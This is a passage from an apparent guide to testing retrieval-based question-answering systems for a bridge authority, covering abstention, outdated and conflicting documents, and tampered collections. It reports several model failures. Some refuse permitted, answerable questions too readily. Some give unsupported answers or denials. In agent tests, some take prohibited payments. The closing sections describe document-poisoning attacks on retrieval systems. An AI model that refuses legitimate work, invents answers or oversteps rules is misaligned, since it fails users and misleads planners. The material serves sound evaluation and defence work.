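Every question in the bridge authority's test so far has an answer in the authority's documents, because the writers started each question from a passage that contained one. A refusal can therefore only lose marks, and the test does not penalise a system for answering every question, with or without evidence. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) finds the same gap in training, where nothing penalises a model for unsupported answers if all the training examples have answers.

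Real collections have gaps, as the Warsaw students' questions showed. They also contain old editions and contradictions, and may include documents that someone has tampered with. The evaluator has to create these conditions on purpose to find out how a system behaves under them.

### Six cases to build

| Case | How to make it | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Remove every document that answers a checked question | Say that the documents do not contain the answer |
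| Near match | Remove the documents on one aircraft variant or software version and keep those on similar ones | Say which variants the documents cover, without applying their values to the missing one |
| False premise | Reword a question so that it assumes something the documents contradict | Correct the assumption and cite the source |
| Superseded edition | Keep an old and a new edition that differ on one value | Give the current value and name its edition |
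| Documents in conflict | Find two documents in force that disagree, or create the disagreement in a test copy | Report both values and refer the user to whoever can settle it |
| Tampered document | Have the security team change a value in an isolated copy of the collection | Do not rely on the changed document, and warn the user |

The quickest way to make many unanswerable questions is to split the collection by date. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) did this with the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The team indexed the pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and wrote 300 questions from pages created later, plus 700 answerable ones from the older pages. A second model searched the older pages to check that they didn't contain answers to the 300. The team also dropped questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that the answer was missing.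 A bridge authority could index everything up to the end of 2024 and write questions from the 2025 inspection reports.

*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) uses a simpler method, giving the language model five irrelevant documents and checking whether it responds that they are insufficient. This tests the model without the search and is probably too easy, because a real search returns the closest passages it can find, and these often look useful. For 71 per cent of the unanswerable DeclineCraft questions, the search returned a passage that matched the situation described but lacked the fact needed to answer.

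A false premise also needs a different response from one that the documents can't confirm. One DeclineCraft question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. One model replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item, so it gave no protection, and then offered the figure for gold. But the armour exists and gives 4 points. A security assistant that responded this way to a flaw published yesterday would tell staff there was nothing to patch.

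Some published tests require a system to abstain even when it cannot reasonably be expected to detect the error. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and treats abstention as the only right response. A model might manage this if it remembers the fact from training, but it would not remember a load limit that was never published. A fair test must therefore also leave the unaltered report in the collection or give the system some way to check where a document came from.

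### How well models abstain

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a program that writes six kinds of unanswerable request for any document collection. These are requests with false premises, requests for missing facts, vague requests, nonsensical requests, unsafe requests, and requests for something the system can't produce, such as a photograph. They tested 27 combinations of search methods, models and prompts on four public collections, and no combination was best on all four. An organisation therefore can't assume that the settings that worked best on other documents will work best on its own.

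*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that leading models could answer and introduced flaws into the question or passage, such as a contradiction or a missing fact. Each type of flaw came in three strengths. The mildest should not stop a careful reader from answering, so the test also detects models that refuse too readily. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason. The best model did this 73.0 per cent of the time with a single document and 47.4 per cent with several. GPT-4o missed only 4.3 per cent of the necessary refusals in the single-document test, but it refused more than 60 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

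These are older models, but *DeclineCraft* tested 27 more recent and older ones in 2026, and the problem remains. It ran them in 40 configurations, with thinking switched on or off where possible. On the unanswerable questions, the models acknowledged lacking the answer 17.1 per cent of the time without documents and 56.4 per cent with one search. When they could ask for up to two more searches, the figure fell to 46.4 per cent, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent. In one case, a model rightly abstained after the first search, then searched again, found a passage about a similar creature and answered from that. A team that adds repeated searching to improve accuracy should therefore rerun its unanswerable questions.

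In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), retrieval seems to have made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. But the questions came from ordinary benchmarks, and retrieval supplied the answers to many of them, so some of the fall was desirable. Abstention rates mean little unless the evaluator reports answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

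Joren and colleagues classified examples by whether the retrieved text was enough to give a definite answer. Their automatic rater was right on 93 per cent of 115 hand-labelled examples. When the text was insufficient, models answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly through memory, inference or luck. A safety test should not give credit for such answers, because a planner can't check them against a source.

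*DeclineCraft* found no significant association between abstention and either model size or release date. The result for release date changes if unsupported denials, such as the one about copper armour, are counted as abstentions instead of failures. The evidence comes from one game's wiki, so it can't predict the abstention rate for Army doctrine, but it is a good reason to test a new model's refusals instead of assuming they have improved.

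### Scoring answers and refusals together

Suppose the authority tests two systems on 400 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 340 | 300 |
| Answerable, wrong | 40 | 12 |
| Answerable, refused | 20 | 88 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 30 | 8 |
| Unanswerable, refused | 70 | 92 |
| Accuracy, counting proper refusals as correct | 82.0% | 78.4% |
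| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 17.1% | 6.3% |

A has the higher accuracy, but 70 of its 410 answers are wrong, compared with 20 of B's 320. A planner who receives an answer from A is nearly three times as likely to be misled as one who receives an answer from B. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because wrong answers and needless refusals lower it equally.

The authority also has to decide how to count mixed responses. *MARO* (2026) has a separate category for responses that decline and then answer, which a simple split into answers and refusals misses. "The documents do not give a limit, but it is probably 20 tonnes" should count as an answer because it gives the driver a number to act on. A denial without support in the documents should also count as an answer.

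B's caution leads it to refuse questions it could answer. If headquarters staff ask 200 questions a day and 160 are answerable, B needlessly refuses about 35 of the 160 and A about 8. If each answer takes ten minutes to look up by hand, staff spend nearly six hours a day on B's needless refusals. Staff under pressure may rely on memory instead or stop using the system, and in an emergency they may not have ten minutes to check the manual.

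A system can also be too cautious without refusing. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 500 invented lung-cancer treatment proposals. In 60 cases, the treatment had good support but a specialist needed to review it, for example because the patient was very frail. The most accurate set-up that used a language model scored 90.1 out of 100 for safety but got all 60 wrong. It rejected 29 of the treatments and approved the other 31 without noting the need for review. The best response to many engineering questions is also a conditional answer, so the test needs a category for such answers.

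To compare A and B, let a needless refusal cost 1 and a wrong answer cost $w$. The total costs are

$$C_A=70w+20,\qquad C_B=20w+88,$$

which are equal when $w$ is 1.36. B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 1.36 times as much harm as a needless refusal. In most safety-critical work it does far more. The figure depends on the mix of questions, however. If only 5 per cent of real questions are unanswerable, the break-even cost rises to about 2.1.

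Peng and colleagues combine the two groups differently, giving a weight of 0.7 to correctness on answerable questions and 0.3 to acceptable responses on unanswerable ones. If every proper refusal counts as acceptable, A scores 0.805 and B 0.801. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B scores higher, 0.818 to 0.790. Peng and colleagues advise users to choose their own weights, but no choice solves the main problem, which is that a wrong answer to an answerable question lowers the score as much as a refusal does.

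The limit on critical errors should therefore still come first, and the authority can then prefer the acceptable system that refuses least. The authority may also be able to adjust a system before rejecting it. Joren and colleagues trained a small model to predict wrong answers from the language model's stated confidence and a label for whether the retrieved text was sufficient. The system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, which can be moved to make the system more or less cautious. This raised the proportion of correct answers, among those given, by 2 to 10 per cent.

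If A withheld its 90 riskiest answers, it would give 320, the same number as B. If 50 of those 90 were wrong, it would also match B's 20 errors. The authority should set the threshold for withholding answers using its development questions and measure the result on the locked ones.

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline answerable questions. In *DeclineCraft*, training raised the rate at which a small model acknowledged missing knowledge from 35.7 to 89.3 per cent, but the trained model attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that models differed markedly in how often they abstained when they had enough evidence. If a supplier reports only the refusal rate on unanswerable questions, readers cannot tell how often the model declines answerable ones.

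### When the system can act

Missing evidence matters even more when a system can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents, which use software tools to complete requests. It contains 300 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent is asked to pay a bill of $42,800. The approver's limit is $30,000 in one version, which prohibits the payment, and $50,000 in the other, which permits it. The request and the tools are the same in both, so an agent that always pays or always refuses gets one version wrong.

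The team then hid facts such as the approver's limit and left everything else true. In another condition, an agent could recover the hidden facts by querying an audit tool. Results from five of the ten models show the range.

| Model | Completed permitted tasks, all facts visible | Prohibited action, all facts visible | Prohibited action, facts hidden | Prohibited action, audit tool available | Checked and acted correctly in both versions |
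|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 51.0% | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 57.0% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.0% | 77.3% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 3.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 85.3% | 75.7% | 88.3% | 87.7% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-14B completed the most permitted tasks because it usually went ahead whatever the rules were. GPT-6-Luna was the safest when facts were hidden, but it completed only half of the permitted tasks even when every fact was visible. DeepSeek was much better at checking the missing facts and then acting correctly in both versions.

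The figures for prohibited actions count a task as a failure if the agent took a prohibited action in any condition tested, so they are higher than the chance of failure on one attempt. With facts hidden, GPT-6-Luna took a prohibited action at least once in 21.0 per cent of tasks, but on average in 7.9 per cent of the conditions tested. Zhang and colleagues used the small, fast versions of the GPT and Claude models, and larger ones may do better.

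The paired design would suit the bridge authority. A tester could ask an agent to approve a route for a 15-tonne lorry, with a weight limit of 12 tonnes in one version and 20 in the other. The tester would hide the limit and see whether the agent approves the route, refuses it or looks for the current report.

### Outdated and conflicting documents

A superseded report is hard to catch because it looks like good evidence. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context doesn't require the text to be correct, so the 2019 report counts as sufficient context for the answer "20 tonnes". A test for missing evidence would therefore not detect the problem.

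Search methods don't reliably favour newer documents. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60, where both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline. A correction may also use different words from the original. In *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asks whether a flaw in a software package is still unpatched. The search finds the notice announcing the flaw but ranks the release note for the patch 420th out of 2,300 documents, and the system wrongly reports that no patch exists.

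Outdated documents can cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real changes in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without documents and wrongly after seeing an outdated one. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened to 30 per cent of correct answers from a Llama model and 37 per cent from a Qwen model. An instruction to follow the document raised the rates to 66 and 75 per cent. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, switched to a wrong answer on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly.

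MATE's prompt tells the model to keep strictly to the manual, which is similar to the instruction that caused the problem. Removing such an instruction would not help the bridge planner much, because the new limit is unpublished. A better remedy is to mark the old report as outdated or remove it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested what a label on an outdated document should contain. They showed models the same old document with a current date either before or after the guidance changed. Publication dates alone had little effect. When the text stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A label such as "superseded on 3 March 2025" is therefore much more useful than "published 2019".

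*ContextNest* (2026) uses a test that is easy to copy. Its developers wrote archived versions of six documents, each contradicting the current version on five facts, and asked one question about each fact. They ran the same keyword search with and without the archived versions in the index. The difference between the two runs shows how much harm the archived versions do. A bridge authority wouldn't need to write archived versions because it already has real old reports.

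Scoring must check answers for the old value as well as the new one. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) includes checks for answers that report only the outdated information. When two documents in force disagree, the evaluator should require the answer to give both values. A planner who learns that one document sets the bridge's weight limit at 12 tonnes and another at 20 can keep lorries over 12 tonnes off it until an engineer settles the matter. *RefusalBench* instead treats a refusal as the correct response in such cases.

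### Altered documents

Someone who can change the document collection can change the answers without changing the language model. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found that document tampering was the largest topic, at 28.4 per cent of the security literature. There was more research on attacks than on defences. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) add in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that systems running on local devices are vulnerable to index tampering and harder to monitor. This matters for air-gapped military networks, where each site may hold a separate copy of the index.

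The study by He on UK building regulations measured the effect of altered text in an isolated copy of the collection. In the most severe test, the system gave the planted value instead of the true one for 33 of 150 questions. The correct value disappeared from about six in ten answers. Users would have had little warning, because accuracy fell by 21.6 points while the share of answers worded firmly fell by only 4.3.

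Ordinary accuracy can miss the problem in two ways. First, most test questions may be unrelated to the altered provisions. In the study, accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 4 points (95 per cent interval from a loss of 9.1 points to a gain of 0.7). Second, an answer can contain the true value and still mislead. The study included false amendment notices for three provisions, and all 18 answers repeated the false change as current. The scoring still marked 10 of them correct because they also contained the true value, including all six about a notice that lowered the required height of a roof guard from 1,100 to 1,000 mm.

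Faithfulness scores don't catch errors that come from an altered document, because they check the answer against the retrieved text, which includes that document. Recall@k can stay perfect if the search returns the genuine passage alongside the false one. If a language model writes the test questions after the alteration, even the reference answer may be false.

A low rate of successful tampering can also be misleading. The same study compared several safeguards on 72 questions with altered documents and 78 without.

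| Safeguard | Gave the false value | Refused | Correct, altered documents | Correct, unaffected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Use only passages from registered documents | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Refuse if the cited text does not confirm the answer | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that the combined safeguards stop every attempt, even though they also stop most correct answers. The evaluator should require all four figures.

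The register of approved documents did much better, but it checks only where a document came from. An official report with a typing error would pass, and the system could ignore a genuine amendment that nobody had registered. Some false content still reached the model through summaries that the indexing program had made from the altered documents, so the authority should rebuild the whole index after removing a suspect document.

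*RAGStress* (2026) pairs each of 14,042 clean documents with 12 corrupted versions, covering four types of corruption at three levels of severity, so a tester can see how quickly answers get worse as the damage increases. For routine checks, the bridge authority could keep a few dozen load-limit questions with answers copied from signed paper reports. It could run them after every update to the collection and check that any changed answer results from an approved change in the documents.
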